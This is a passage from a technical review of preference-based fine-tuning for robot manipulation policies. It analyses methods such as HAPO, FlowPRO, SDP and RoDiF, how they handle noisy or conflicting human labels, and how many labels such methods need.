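| Trajectory-level loss, as in GRAPE | 41.5% |
| KTO | 44.5% |
| HAPO | 48.0% |

The paper reports an average of 43.5% for KTO, but KTO's four task scores average 44.5%. Every task score is an even percentage, which suggests 50 trials per task. If so, HAPO succeeded seven more times than KTO in 200 trials each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

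The differences were larger on a real robot that had to fit a square block onto a peg. Across familiar conditions and three kinds of change to the scene, HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, the trajectory-level loss in 36, the starting policy in 25 and DAgger in 22. Each method learned from 20 corrected attempts.

The ten-step rule is crude. It covers half a second at the 20 actions per second used in the real robot's demonstrations. If the gripper had been drifting off course for two seconds, HAPO would label the first second and a half as good.

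HAPO needs token probabilities, so it can't train a flow-matching VLA directly. Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, ran DPO on both OpenVLA and π0.5. For π0.5, Liu used the average velocity error at four flow times in place of the log-probability. The preference pairs came from simulation rollouts with noise added to the policies' actions, rather than from people. Liu collected about 200 pairs for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

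DPO did not change π0.5's measured scores. When Liu retested the original model, it scored 100, 98, 100 and 94 per cent, exactly as it did after DPO. Liu reports a gain of 1.15 points by comparing the 98.0 per cent average after DPO with the published figure for the original model. These scores were already so high that the benchmark left little room for improvement. OpenVLA rose from 62.75 to 73.2 per cent, still below the 76.5 per cent average of its published scores without DPO. Liu attributes the low starting point to different decoding settings. The experiment shows that DPO with velocity errors can run on a VLA without damaging it, but provides little evidence that it helps.

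### Returning to the moment before the mistake

In FlowPRO (Wu et al., preprint, June 2026), the operator rebuilds the physical scene because it cannot be reloaded like a simulated one.

1. The operator sees an error coming and triggers a rollback. The arms return to an earlier position that the operator chooses, ideally just before the error began. The robot's movement from that moment until the interruption becomes the losing trajectory.
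2. A virtual-reality headset shows the operator the camera image from the earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back where they were.
3. The operator steers the arms through the correct movement, which becomes the winning trajectory.

The two trajectories start from the same situation but then diverge. The recording shows what the robot did later on the failed path but not what it should have done, so FlowPRO computes a recovery.

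Suppose the gripper is a centimetre to the left of where it should be. A program finds the pose on the operator's path that is most similar in position, rotation and gripper opening, and takes the 50 steps that follow it, or one second of motion. For its first 35 steps, the synthetic winner follows a smooth curve from the gripper's actual position to the point the operator's path reaches after 35 steps. It then follows the operator's path for the remaining 15. The loser is the robot's actual motion during that second.

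States on the operator's path and in the original demonstrations have no recorded losing action. For these states, FlowPRO uses the same action as both winner and loser, so the comparison cancels and only the other parts of the loss have an effect. The winning and losing actions differ only at states on the failed path, where most of the winning action is a curve that nobody demonstrated.

Such a curve could run into an obstacle. The program reduces this risk by leaving out starting points in the last second of the failed path, where collisions are most likely. Wu and colleagues saw no failures they could trace to the curves. The method could still fail if the robot had moved an object before that last second, because the curve would lead the gripper to the object's old position.

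### A loss with a brake

FlowPRO scores an action by how far its velocity error ℓ has fallen since the start of the round:

r(a) = (β/2) · [ℓ_ref(a) − ℓ(a)], with β = 3.5

A positive score suggests that the action has become more likely than under the reference. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the scores of the winner and loser, the full loss for a pair is

L = ⅓ · (C + P) + ℓ(a⁺)

C = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

P = −½ · [log σ(r⁺) + log σ(−r⁺) + log σ(r⁻) + log σ(−r⁻)]

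C is the DPO loss, and ℓ(a⁺) is ordinary imitation of the winner. P is the proximal regulariser, which Wu and colleagues adapted from proximalized preference optimization, a language-model method. P is smallest when both scores are zero and grows as either score moves away from zero.

Suppose training has made the policy much worse at both movements, with scores of −10 for the winner and −14 for the loser. This counts as progress under plain DPO, because C has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02, but not under the full loss, because P has risen from 1.39 to 12.

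The regulariser also limits how far the comparison pushes the winner and loser apart. Leaving imitation aside, C + P is lowest at r⁺ = 0.76 and r⁻ = −0.76, where the Bradley-Terry model gives the winner an 82 per cent chance of being preferred. Beyond that point, pushing the loser further away raises P by more than it lowers C.

P works against improvement on the winner as well. But with these settings, its pull where winner and loser are identical is at most 0.58 times as strong as imitation's, so the policy can still learn from the operator. The scores are still velocity errors rather than true log-ratios, and P can't correct that mismatch.

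FlowPRO repeats the process for three rounds. In each, an operator corrects the latest policy, which also becomes the new reference. The newest corrections make up 80 per cent of every training batch in the first round and 70 per cent in later rounds. The rest is older corrections and the original demonstrations.

### Four tasks for two arms

Wu and colleagues tested FlowPRO on a two-armed robot with four tasks. The robot had to put two cosmetics containers into a holder, cap a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip held by its other arm, and unzip a pencil case, put a pen inside and zip it again. They fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 separately, with 90 to 161 corrections per task over the three rounds. Each success rate is an average over three training seeds, with 100 attempts per seed according to the main text.

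| Method | Success across tasks and models | Average | FlowPRO's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 80–88% | 84.1% | 8–15 |
| DAgger with FlowPRO's batch mix | 85–93% | 89.3% | 4–9 |
| Trajectory-level preferences | 87–95% | 91.3% | 3–7 |
| Advantage conditioning | 88–94% | 91.5% | 2–7 |
| FlowPRO | 92–99% | 96.0% | |

FlowPRO had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time in all eight combinations of task and model. The paper's statistical appendix describes 100 attempts per result in total, not 300. Even with 100 attempts, the combined lead over each competitor is too large to attribute to chance. The individual margins are less certain, especially the two-point lead over advantage conditioning on the USB task.

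Giving new corrections more weight in each batch, without using any losers, accounts for 5.1 of the 11.9 points by which FlowPRO leads DAgger (second row of the table). Losers may not account for all of the rest, because it is unclear whether this version of DAgger was also trained on the computed recoveries. Its printed formula uses the winner from every stored pair, which would include the recoveries, but the description mentions only the operator's corrections. If the recoveries were left out, some of FlowPRO's advantage comes from having more examples to imitate.

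The advantage-conditioned method is a simplified form of π\*0.6. It has no value network, and it labels every state on the operator's path "positive" and every state on the failed path "negative". It still learns from the failures, so the comparison tests whether a label works better as an input to the policy or as part of the loss, and here it worked better in the loss. The result is weaker evidence about Physical Intelligence's full method, because that method's value network can detect a good movement within a failed attempt.

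### Why pairs at single states did better

The trajectory-level competitor used FlowPRO's loss but added up the scores of all the states in a trajectory before comparing them, which weakens the training signal at each state. Leaving imitation aside, C + P is lowest when the winner's score exceeds the loser's by about 1.5. In a trajectory-level comparison over 100 states, each state needs to contribute only 0.015 to that gap on average. With single-state pairs, training aims for a gap of about 1.5 at every state that has a real contrast.

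A regulariser on the total can also fail to penalise large changes in the policy. If one state's score rises by 10 and another's falls by 10, the total and P stay the same, although the policy has changed a lot at both states.

Part of the deficit may come from the implementation. Wu and colleagues couldn't fit whole trajectories into memory, so they trained on a sample of the states, and the policy learned the operator's path only partially. They could have trained on every state by processing the states one at a time, as is done with recorded denoising paths.

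GRAPE's results suggest the opposite, since its trajectory-level loss beat single-step DPO by 11 points on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise at the level of single steps. Finer labels help only if they are correct, and a program that spreads an attempt's score over its steps will often mark a good movement as bad. FlowPRO's labels are better grounded because both actions respond to the same observation, and the losing one comes from a short stretch of movement that an operator had a reason to stop. HAPO also bases its labels on when the operator intervened, and it too outperformed a trajectory-level loss.

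### Do the losing actions help?

Wu and colleagues examined the components of the loss separately on the cosmetics task, after a single round of training. "Unfamiliar" means the objects started in areas the original demonstrations never covered.

| Training loss | Familiar starts | Unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 94% | 91% |
| Without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
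| DPO and imitation, no regulariser | 87% | 70% |
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |

From familiar positions, the policy trained with the full loss succeeded in only four more attempts out of 100 than the one trained by imitation, a difference that could be chance. From unfamiliar positions, it succeeded in 16 more. Wu and colleagues explain that the policy has learned which movements to avoid and so stays away from nearby failures.

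The losing actions didn't help without the regulariser, since adding plain DPO to imitation gave slightly lower scores than imitation alone. In that version, the winner's score stayed high while the loser's fell without limit. Their contribution with the regulariser is less clear, because the full loss differs from imitation in both the comparison and the regulariser, and no run added only the regulariser to imitation. Some of the 16 points could therefore come from keeping the policy close to its reference.

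DPO alone failed in the way described in the previous section, with both movements becoming less likely. The DPO loss is also constant when the winner and loser are identical, so this version learned nothing from the operator's path or the original demonstrations and spent all 25,000 steps pushing pairs apart. Liu trained for only 500 steps, with one pair at a time and a much smaller scale on the scores, which probably explains why DPO did no visible harm to π0.5 in that experiment.

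### What depends on the operator

All of FlowPRO's results come from one model of robot. Wu and colleagues built the competing methods themselves, adapting both the trajectory-level loss and advantage conditioning to their own data, so specialists in those methods might have got better results with them. The three training seeds varied the shuffling of the data and the initial parameters, so they don't show how much the results would change with another operator's corrections.

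The operator decides when to interrupt and how far to roll back, and these choices could matter a great deal. Suppose the gripper begins to tilt a container two seconds before it hits the rim of the holder. If the operator rolls back five seconds from the collision, the losing trajectory includes three seconds of good movement. If they roll back only one second, the correction begins with the container already tilted, and the policy never learns to keep it straight. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned failure detector could trigger the rollback, so that a person would only need to make the correction.

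The operator also has to be able to restore the scene. They can put a container back on its mark, but they can't easily return a crumpled fabric case to its earlier shape, and they can't undo a spill. In a small survey of the people who collected the data, about 56 per cent agreed that resetting was quick and easy, the lowest agreement among five questions about the system.

### Corrections without a reset

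*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets both actions for the same observation, without rebuilding anything, by keeping the policy running while the operator has control. At each step the robot carries out the operator's action, and the system records what the policy would have done. The robot never executes the rejected action, so that action can't damage anything, but nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

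Their method, SDP, doesn't push the policy away from the loser. It uses the distance between the two actions to decide how exactly the policy should copy the operator. An action a is acceptable if

‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ q · ‖a⁻ − a⁺‖

where q is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose the operator moves the gripper to 10 cm, the policy proposed 16 cm, and q is 0.5. Anything from 7 to 13 cm is then acceptable. If the policy later proposes 11 cm and the operator still moves to 10, the range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10.5.

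To train a diffusion policy on such a range, SDP samples new action chunks from the policy. After every denoising step, it replaces any action outside its range with the operator's action. SDP then trains the policy to imitate the resulting chunks with the ordinary denoising loss, so it doesn't need probabilities or a substitute for them. Sampling the chunks takes about 38 per cent of the training time.

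Li and colleagues compared SDP with imitation alone and imitation plus a DPO loss on four simulated tasks, using a program as the teacher. With accurate corrections, average success was 91.8 per cent for SDP, 87.8 for imitation alone and 69.1 for imitation plus DPO. When the researchers added random noise to the teacher's actions, the averages fell to 86.5, 71.1 and 62.1 per cent. The DPO result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that a plain comparison loss doesn't improve on imitating the corrections. Li and colleagues suggest that ranking two chunks leaves too much of a large action space unconstrained.

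People gave the corrections in two experiments with real robot arms. In one, the robot pushed a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. When trained on 50 demonstrations, neither SDP nor imitation solved any of 40 hard starting positions. With 40 corrected episodes added, SDP solved 35 and imitation solved 23. SDP may have had an advantage because the corrections came from episodes in which it controlled the robot, so they addressed its mistakes.

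The other experiment, assembling a small round table, shows how useful corrections are simply as demonstrations. Both methods did better with 30 demonstrations plus corrections than with 60 demonstrations, although the two datasets were about the same size. Tightening the parts made up 41 per cent of the demonstrated steps but wasn't where the robot usually failed, while the corrections focused on the difficult insertions.

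SDP also beat imitation by about 10 percentage points on the table when it learned from demonstrations alone. Demonstrations contain no losing actions, so Li and colleagues created artificial ones to set the acceptable range. Part of SDP's advantage must therefore come from tolerating small deviations from the teacher, not from information about the robot's mistakes.

SDP compares preferred and rejected actions along the operator's path, while FlowPRO compares them along the failed path. FlowPRO could get both kinds of comparison by running its policy in the background during each correction. The policy's actions would then serve as the rejected ones in states where FlowPRO now uses the operator's action as both preferred and rejected.

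## Wrong and conflicting labels

A wrong comparison pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, whereas a clumsy correction still moves the arm roughly the right way. Suppose a robot carries a cup past a bottle, once on the left and once on the right, and six of ten people prefer the left in their answers while four choose the right. The two routes may be almost equally good, so that each answer was nearly random. All ten people may prefer the left, and four of them pressed the wrong key. Or four may really want the cup to pass on the right, perhaps because of where they are sitting.

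The ten answers look the same in all three cases, but the robot should behave differently in each. If the routes are equally good, either will do. If four people made a mistake, the robot should always go left. If people disagree, the best route depends on whom the robot is serving.

### Near-ties

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for contradictory answers. If one route is preferred in six answers out of ten, the model fits a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so the disagreement is useful evidence that the two routes are nearly equal. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) also models how uncertain each person is, and calibrates this separately for every user because one person's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain". It reports state-of-the-art results both in predicting preferences and in users' ratings.

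### How one wrong label outweighs many right ones

With a score gap of 6, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that only about one answer in 400 will contradict the scores, so an accidental wrong answer on such an easy pair has a strong effect on the logistic loss. The table shows how strongly a single label affects the score gap, measured by the size of the gradient. A correct label widens the gap and a wrong one narrows it.

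| Current score gap | Right label | Wrong label | Wrong label, if the model assumes one answer in ten is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.04 |

At a gap of 3, one wrong label affects training as much as 20 right ones. This does little harm if the network can only learn a general rule such as "left is better". With one wrong label in 20, the effects cancel out at a gap of about 3, and the network still ranks the routes correctly. The damage starts when the network can tell individual pairs apart, because fitting the few wrong labels one by one then lowers the loss most and makes movements that people dislike more likely.

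The last column shows how Christiano and colleagues limit the damage by allowing for random answers. They replace the predicted probability σ(x) with 0.9 · σ(x) + 0.05, so an answer that contradicts a wide gap is treated as a probable mistake and has less influence on training.

*α-DPO*, which addresses diffusion models in general rather than robot policies, shows that the standard DPO loss minimises the forward KL divergence and traces the problem to that divergence. For a single comparison, it equals −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer, so it grows without limit as P approaches zero. The method replaces it with a divergence that bounds the influence of outliers. This doesn't contradict Shan and colleagues' case for forward KL, because they use it to penalise how far the policy has moved from its reference, not how badly it fits the labels.

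Earlier work on learned rewards often tried to clean the data instead. Vatsa and colleagues list RIME (2024) among several data-filtering methods. Such filters typically remove answers to which the current model assigns very low probability, which can also remove correct answers that would have exposed the model's mistakes. For diffusion policies, *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced an "anti-noise" preference loss, but a critic chose the preferred actions, so the loss guarded against the critic's errors rather than a person's.

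### Labels as votes on policies

RoDiF, the DPO method that works with recorded denoising paths, handles wrong labels without filtering labels or assuming a pattern of errors. In their February 2026 preprint, Vatsa and colleagues treat each label as a vote on which policies to keep. A policy gets the vote if it favours the winner over the loser more than the reference policy does. If every label were right, the policy the user wants would get every vote, so one could discard any policy that missed one. But if even one label were wrong, this rule would discard the policy the user wants.

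Suppose a user wants the cup to clear the bottle by 6 cm and prefers whichever clearance is closer to that. The user correctly marks 7 cm as better than 1 cm and 6 cm as better than 10 cm, then presses the wrong key and marks 4 cm as better than 6 cm.

| Clearance the policy aims for | 7 over 1 | 6 over 10 | 4 over 6 (wrong) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 cm | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 4 to 5 cm | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
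| 5 to 8 cm | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Above 8 cm | yes | no | no | 1 |

Requiring all three votes leaves only clearances of 4 to 5 cm and rules out the 6 cm that the user wants. RoDiF relaxes this requirement with a tolerance η, the share of votes that a policy may miss. If η is one third, two votes are enough, and all clearances up to 8 cm stay admissible.

Vatsa and colleagues prove that the wanted policy is never ruled out if the share of wrong labels is at most η. But the proof doesn't distinguish it from the other policies that remain. In this example, a policy that passes 1 cm from the bottle also remains, and it would take more labels to rule it out.

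Yes-or-no votes provide no gradient, so the practical loss softens them. As in the DPO loss, let x be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, multiplied by α. The soft vote is V = σ(x), and with N votes the loss is

L = −log σ( V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N − (1 − η) · N )

apart from a scaling factor close to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 votes and η is 0.3, so the target is 700. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference, every x is zero and every soft vote is ½, for a total of 500. While the total is well below 700, the loss is practically 700 minus the total. Each label then pulls with a strength of σ(x) · (1 − σ(x)), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3 in either direction. A wrong label therefore pulls no harder than a right one with the same size of gap, so the majority wins. Once the total is a few votes past 700, the loss is close to zero and training practically stops,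 ideally before the policy starts to fit the wrong labels.

This arithmetic helps explain an experiment by Vatsa and colleagues. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, η worked best when it matched or slightly exceeded the error rate, and 0.8 was far too high. They say that such a high setting discards valid but imperfect trajectories. A simpler explanation is that 0.8 sets the target at only 200 votes out of 1,000, and the untrained policy already has 500, so training barely changes it.

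RoDiF pairs the two attempts decision by decision, so each answer adds many votes, and some of them are wrong even when the answer is correct. The tolerance also covers these wrong votes, which is another reason to set it above the share of wrong answers.

### Five simulated tasks

The experiments used five simulated manipulation tasks that the pretrained policies could each do in more than one way. In Avoid, for instance, the robot reaches a finish line by passing obstacles on the left or the right. Vatsa and colleagues chose one behaviour as the preferred one, collected attempts with and without it, and paired every preferred attempt with every rejected one. This gave between 400 and 2,500 pairs per task. They call the labels human preference labels, but they assigned them by behaviour, without anyone comparing two attempts. To simulate mistakes, they permanently inverted the labels on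 a random share of the pairs.

| Task and preferred mode | Preferred mode: before | Clean labels | 30% flipped | Success: before | Clean labels | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid: pass on the left | 20% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing: red block to red target | 20% | 68% | 66% | 58% | 53% | 54% |
| Sorting: red block, then blue | 23% | 38% | 33% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Aligning: push the box from inside | 82% | 90% | 86% | 5% | 12% | 8% |
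| Stacking: red, blue, green | 26% | 52% | 41% | 23% | 29% | 27% |

Avoid is the clearest success, and flipped labels lowered its result by only four points. On Sorting, the robot used the preferred order less than half the time, even with clean labels. Vatsa and colleagues write that success rates rose slightly, but on Pushing success fell by five points with clean labels. Using the preferred mode did not ensure success on Aligning, where the fine-tuned robot pushed from inside, as preferred, in nine attempts out of ten and still failed at the task in most of them.

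Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each evaluation used 100 attempts on Avoid and Pushing, 50 on Sorting, and just 20 on Aligning and Stacking. For example, Pushing scored higher with 20 per cent of its labels flipped than with clean labels, reaching 75 per cent in the preferred mode, and a run with only ten winners and ten losers reached 76 per cent.

The best evidence of robustness comes from Avoid and Pushing, the two tasks where Vatsa and colleagues matched the tolerance η to the error rate they had introduced. They set η to 0 for clean labels, 0.3 for 20 per cent flipped and 0.4 for 30 per cent. A real user wouldn't know the error rate, but could copy the fixed η of 0.45 used on the other three tasks. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, Avoid and Pushing kept about 95 per cent of the gain in the preferred mode that clean labels had produced, while the other three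 kept only 55 to 63 per cent. The fixed tolerance may not be the reason, because those three tasks also used different networks and fewer test attempts.

### RoDiF against other losses

The most informative comparison was between the vote-based loss and a plain DPO loss, with the same recorded paths and other settings. Vatsa and colleagues report that the two did about equally well with clean labels, but DPO fell behind as label errors increased. This is good evidence that the vote-based loss helps, at least against randomly flipped labels.

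They also tested three losses from language-model training. CPO adds an imitation term to the comparison, IPO is designed to reduce overfitting, and SimPO requires the winner to beat the loser by a margin. RoDiF's figures match those for Avoid.

| Method | Preferred mode: clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Success: clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
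| CPO | 69% | 70% | 71% | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| IPO | 63% | 47% | 58% | 65% | 49% | 69% |
| SimPO | 43% | 9% | 21% | 43% | 10% | 27% |

RoDiF did best in every column, but its lead over CPO in the preferred mode fell from 19 points with clean labels to 13 with 30 per cent flipped, so the lead doesn't come from coping better with errors. CPO's scores didn't fall. Vatsa and colleagues say that CPO fails to steer the policy effectively and suggest that its imitation term limits it, yet CPO raised the preferred mode from 20 to about 70 per cent. That term may also protect it from wrong labels.

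SimPO collapsed when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Vatsa and colleagues attribute this to its margin, since requiring a margin makes a loss push even harder on flipped pairs. However, both SimPO and IPO improved when the share of errors rose from 20 to 30 per cent. More errors are unlikely to have helped, so these scores probably vary a lot from run to run.

### Random flips and human mistakes

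Randomly flipped labels are easy to detect when every winning attempt is compared with every losing one. On Avoid, each winning attempt appears in 20 pairs. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random, a winning attempt has a less than 2 per cent chance of losing more than half its pairs. Counting wins would therefore separate the winning attempts from the losing ones almost perfectly before any training. If an annotator instead compared 400 pairs made from 800 different attempts, each attempt would appear only once, so counting wins could not reveal which labels were flipped.

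Human mistakes also follow patterns that depend on their causes. Vatsa and colleagues name fatigue, disagreement between annotators and criteria that change over time as causes. A tired annotator makes more mistakes late in a session, and one who changes their mind halfway through leaves a block of outdated answers. Hejna and colleagues suspected that one of their annotators followed fixed rules, which would also cause consistent departures from the assumed model.

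Suppose that in six of the 20 Avoid attempts that should win, a shadow makes the robot appear to touch an obstacle, and the annotator rejects all six. They lose every comparison, so 120 of the 400 labels are wrong, again 30 per cent. This time counting wins doesn't correct the mistake, because the six attempts have no wins. A policy can also satisfy every label by passing on the left and keeping out of the shadow, whereas no such simple rule would satisfy 120 labels flipped at random.

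RoDiF's guarantee still applies here, because it depends only on how many labels are wrong. At a tolerance of 0.3, the policy that ignores shadows remains admissible. But the policy that avoids shadows agrees with every label, and nothing in the loss favours the one that ignores them. More answers from the same annotator with the same camera would strengthen the error, so a second camera angle might help more than a robust loss.

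The method fails when more than 50 per cent of the labels are wrong, even if the errors are random. Vatsa and colleagues report that the learned mode then flips, which is expected because the majority of labels is the only evidence of what the user wants.

### Groups that want different things

A loss that relies on the majority also doesn't distinguish a mistake from a minority view. If 40 per cent of users want the cup to pass on the right, their answers in a pooled dataset look the same as a 40 per cent error rate. RoDiF with a tolerance of 0.45 would let the policy go against all of those answers.

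*Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) addresses preferences from users with different backgrounds. Its algorithm, Diff-UAPA, adapts a diffusion policy to one user group after another. Like CPL, it assumes that people judge by regret and needs no reward model. It adds a Beta prior, a distribution set in advance that gives the likelihood of each possible probability. Training then searches for the policy that best fits the prior and the new answers together.

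In its simplest form, a Beta prior works like a set of imaginary earlier answers. Let p be the probability that people prefer the left route. With a prior Beta(a, b), and w out of n real answers for the left, the most probable value is

p = (w + a − 1) / (n + a + b − 2)

If three people out of three choose the left, fitting the answers alone puts p, the estimated probability of choosing the left, at 100 per cent, and the score gap grows without limit. A prior with a = b = 3 adds two imaginary answers to each side, which lowers p to 71 per cent. If 30 people out of 30 choose the left, the same prior gives 94 per cent, so p approaches 100 per cent only when many answers agree. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in learning rewards, where people compare some trajectories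 far more often than others.

A prior can also carry information from earlier users. Suppose 16 of 20 people in one group choose the left, and their answers become the prior for a second group, in which all four people choose the right. The combined estimate for the left falls only from 80 per cent to 67 per cent (16/24). Such a small change is sensible if the four people were careless, but if they meant their answers, the robot will still usually take the route that none of them wants.

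Miao and colleagues say their method reduces the influence of inconsistent preferences across user groups, and they report robust alignment in simulated and real-robot tasks with "diverse human preference configurations". That phrase could refer to programmed preferences or to people's own answers. Consistency with earlier groups is the wrong goal for a robot that serves each group separately.

Pooling the answers doesn't produce a compromise either. In the opening example, a six-to-four split gives the left route a score advantage of 0.41. If the reference policy uses both routes equally and α is 1, the best policy goes left 60 per cent of the time. Averaged across users, the robot takes the route a user prefers in only 52 per cent of attempts. If α is 0.1, the robot goes left 98 per cent of the time, and the minority almost never gets its preferred route. Because the scores don't measure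 how much people care, a slight preference shared by six people can outweigh a strong need among the other four.

For an adjustable property such as speed, a middle setting might suit everyone. But if people only compare very slow movements with very fast ones, their answers give no evidence about the speeds in between.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users by their preferences instead of pooling everyone. Its method, PREC, alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and refitting a model for each group, while all groups share one network that represents the robot's behaviour. With only a few answers per user, its policies did better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user on three measures of how well users were served overall. The advantage held when the researchers added noise to the answers. This is plausible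 because a shared policy overrides real differences between users, while a single mistake can easily distort a policy trained on one person's few answers.

Keeping a separate policy for each user can also take fewer resources. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a user's preferences as a compact code that conditions a pretrained diffusion model, so the model can adapt quickly to a new person.

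Both approaches require recording who gave each answer, which also helps separate mistakes from disagreement. If the four people who chose the right-hand route are shown the same pair several more times and choose that route every time, they probably prefer it, though the same camera could have misled them all. If their answers vary, they probably guessed or pressed the wrong key.

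## How many labels are needed, and who gives them

Experiments on robot preferences have used from about a hundred to over three million labels, but these numbers are hard to compare because the experiments counted different things. Asking people the same question several times helps separate mistakes from disagreement, but it takes more of their time.

| Experiment | What is compared | How many | Who or what labelled | What else it used |
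|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | Clips of one or two seconds | 900 pairs | The researchers | Practice in simulation |
| AlignDiff, per robot | Clips of about three seconds, on several attributes | 4,000 labels | 100 crowd workers | Recordings of many trained policies |
| Chen and colleagues, FDPP, per preference | Single states | 1,024 pairs | A person (Push-T); measured distance or angle (stacking) | Demonstrations, practice in simulation |
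| Shan and colleagues, FKPD, "2.5k dense" (also used for CPL) | Segments of 64 steps | About 3.1 million pairs | A program, from estimates of regret | 2,500 recorded episodes |
| The same, "20k sparse" | Segments of 64 steps | 10,000 pairs | The same program | The same episodes |
| Vatsa and colleagues, RoDiF, small Pushing run | Whole attempts | 100 pairs from 20 attempts | The researchers, by behaviour | A pretrained policy |
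| CLIFT | Whole attempts | 100 pairs | One expert | 200 robot attempts per task, rewards proposed by GPT-5.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, FlowPRO, per task | The operator's movement and the robot's | 90–161 corrections, an average of 30–54 per round | The operator | Demonstrations, robot attempts, scene resets |

### Why the counts are not interchangeable

Shan and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the names "2.5k dense" and "20k sparse" count segments rather than labels. The dense set has 312 times as many labels as the sparse one. At three to five seconds per answer, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' annotators, one person would need 8 to 14 hours to label the sparse set and 2,600 to 4,300 hours to label the dense one.

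Most of the dense labels are redundant. The program ranked 2,500 segments by estimated regret, and a perfectly consistent person could produce the same ranking with about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons. The other labels can be inferred, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The extra labels also made little difference to the results. Excluding the Sweep Into task, FKPD's average success rate was 69.5 per cent with the dense set and 70.3 per cent with the sparse one, while CPL's was 65.8 and 65.3 per cent. The sparse set has eight times as many segments, and this variety apparently made up for the fewer comparisons. But in a separate test with a fixed set of 5,000 segments, CPL improved with more comparisons per segment on every task except Plate Slide.

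RoDiF also formed many pairs from few labels in its small run. Vatsa and colleagues write that "10 winner-loser pairs" were enough to reach 76 per cent in the preferred mode on Pushing. But a figure caption describes ten winners and ten losers, and their method pairs every winner with every loser, which gives 100 pairs. An annotator could provide these labels by sorting 20 videos into two piles.

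The result also can't be compared with the 68 per cent from the main experiment, which used 900 pairs from 60 attempts. The preferred behaviour in the small run was pushing the green block to its target, while in the main experiment it was pushing the red block.

The number of different attempts matters more than the number of pairs for learning what the user wants. Suppose the attempts also vary in 100 irrelevant ways, such as whether the arm first moves up or down, with both options equally likely. With three winners and three losers, each of these features has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. About three of the 100 will do so, and they will fit the labels just as well as the feature the user cares about does. With ten winners and ten losers, the chance for each feature falls to about 1 in 500,000.

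Someone also has to find the winning attempts. If the policy shows the desired behaviour in one attempt out of five, collecting ten winners takes about 50 attempts.

A label on a single state is more precise than one on a whole attempt because it concerns an exact position, but many such labels contain no information. Chen and colleagues drew their Push-T pairs at random. For a rule about avoiding a rectangle, a pair is useful only if one state is inside and the other outside. About 330 of the 1,024 pairs are useful if a fifth of the sampled states are inside, and fewer than 100 if a twentieth are. The rest are ties, which FDPP's loss, as printed, ignores.

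A correction, by contrast, produces many training pairs. FlowPRO can start a pair at every step of the failed movement except those in the last second. At 50 steps per second, one correction of a five-second failure gives 200 pairs, although they are all closely related.

### Choosing informative questions

Active querying chooses which pairs to show, to avoid wasting questions. Suppose a user has an ideal distance between the gripper and a bottle, between 0 and 16 cm, and always prefers the movement whose distance is closer to it. Their choice between 4 and 12 cm shows whether the ideal is below or above 8 cm. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so four answers locate the ideal to within 1 cm. If the ideal is 6 cm, reaching the same precision with randomly chosen pairs would take about 20 answers.

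Real preferences involve many features, so the system has to estimate which pair of clips would be most useful to ask about. One simple rule is to pick a pair for which the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer. But that prediction can mean either that the model hasn't learned which clip the person prefers or that the two clips are equally good. In the second case, the person's answer will be close to random.

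An ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same answers, can help separate pairs of clips that the models need more data to judge from pairs that are about equally good. If three models put the chance that a person will prefer the first clip at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the person's answer will help show which model is right. If all three predict 50 per cent, the clips are probably about equally good. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their ensemble's predictions differed most, but this made results worse on some tasks. Predictions can also differ because a clip is unusual, even if clips like it don't matter for the task.

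The FDPP, FKPD and RoDiF experiments did not use active querying. In FlowPRO, the operator chooses when to intervene, which concentrates human effort on situations where the current policy fails.

### Reusing experience and earlier answers

PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made learning from comparisons more efficient by keeping past experience and recalculating its rewards whenever new answers change the reward model. Christiano and colleagues' policy-gradient methods used each batch of experience for an update and then collected more. With PEBBLE, if the 500th answer leads the reward model to favor staying upright, 100,000 old steps can receive more accurate rewards without any new practice.

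PEBBLE also has the robot explore before anyone answers a question, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. The first clips show more varied behaviour as a result, which makes the answers more informative. In its main performance tests, the labels came from a script rather than from people.

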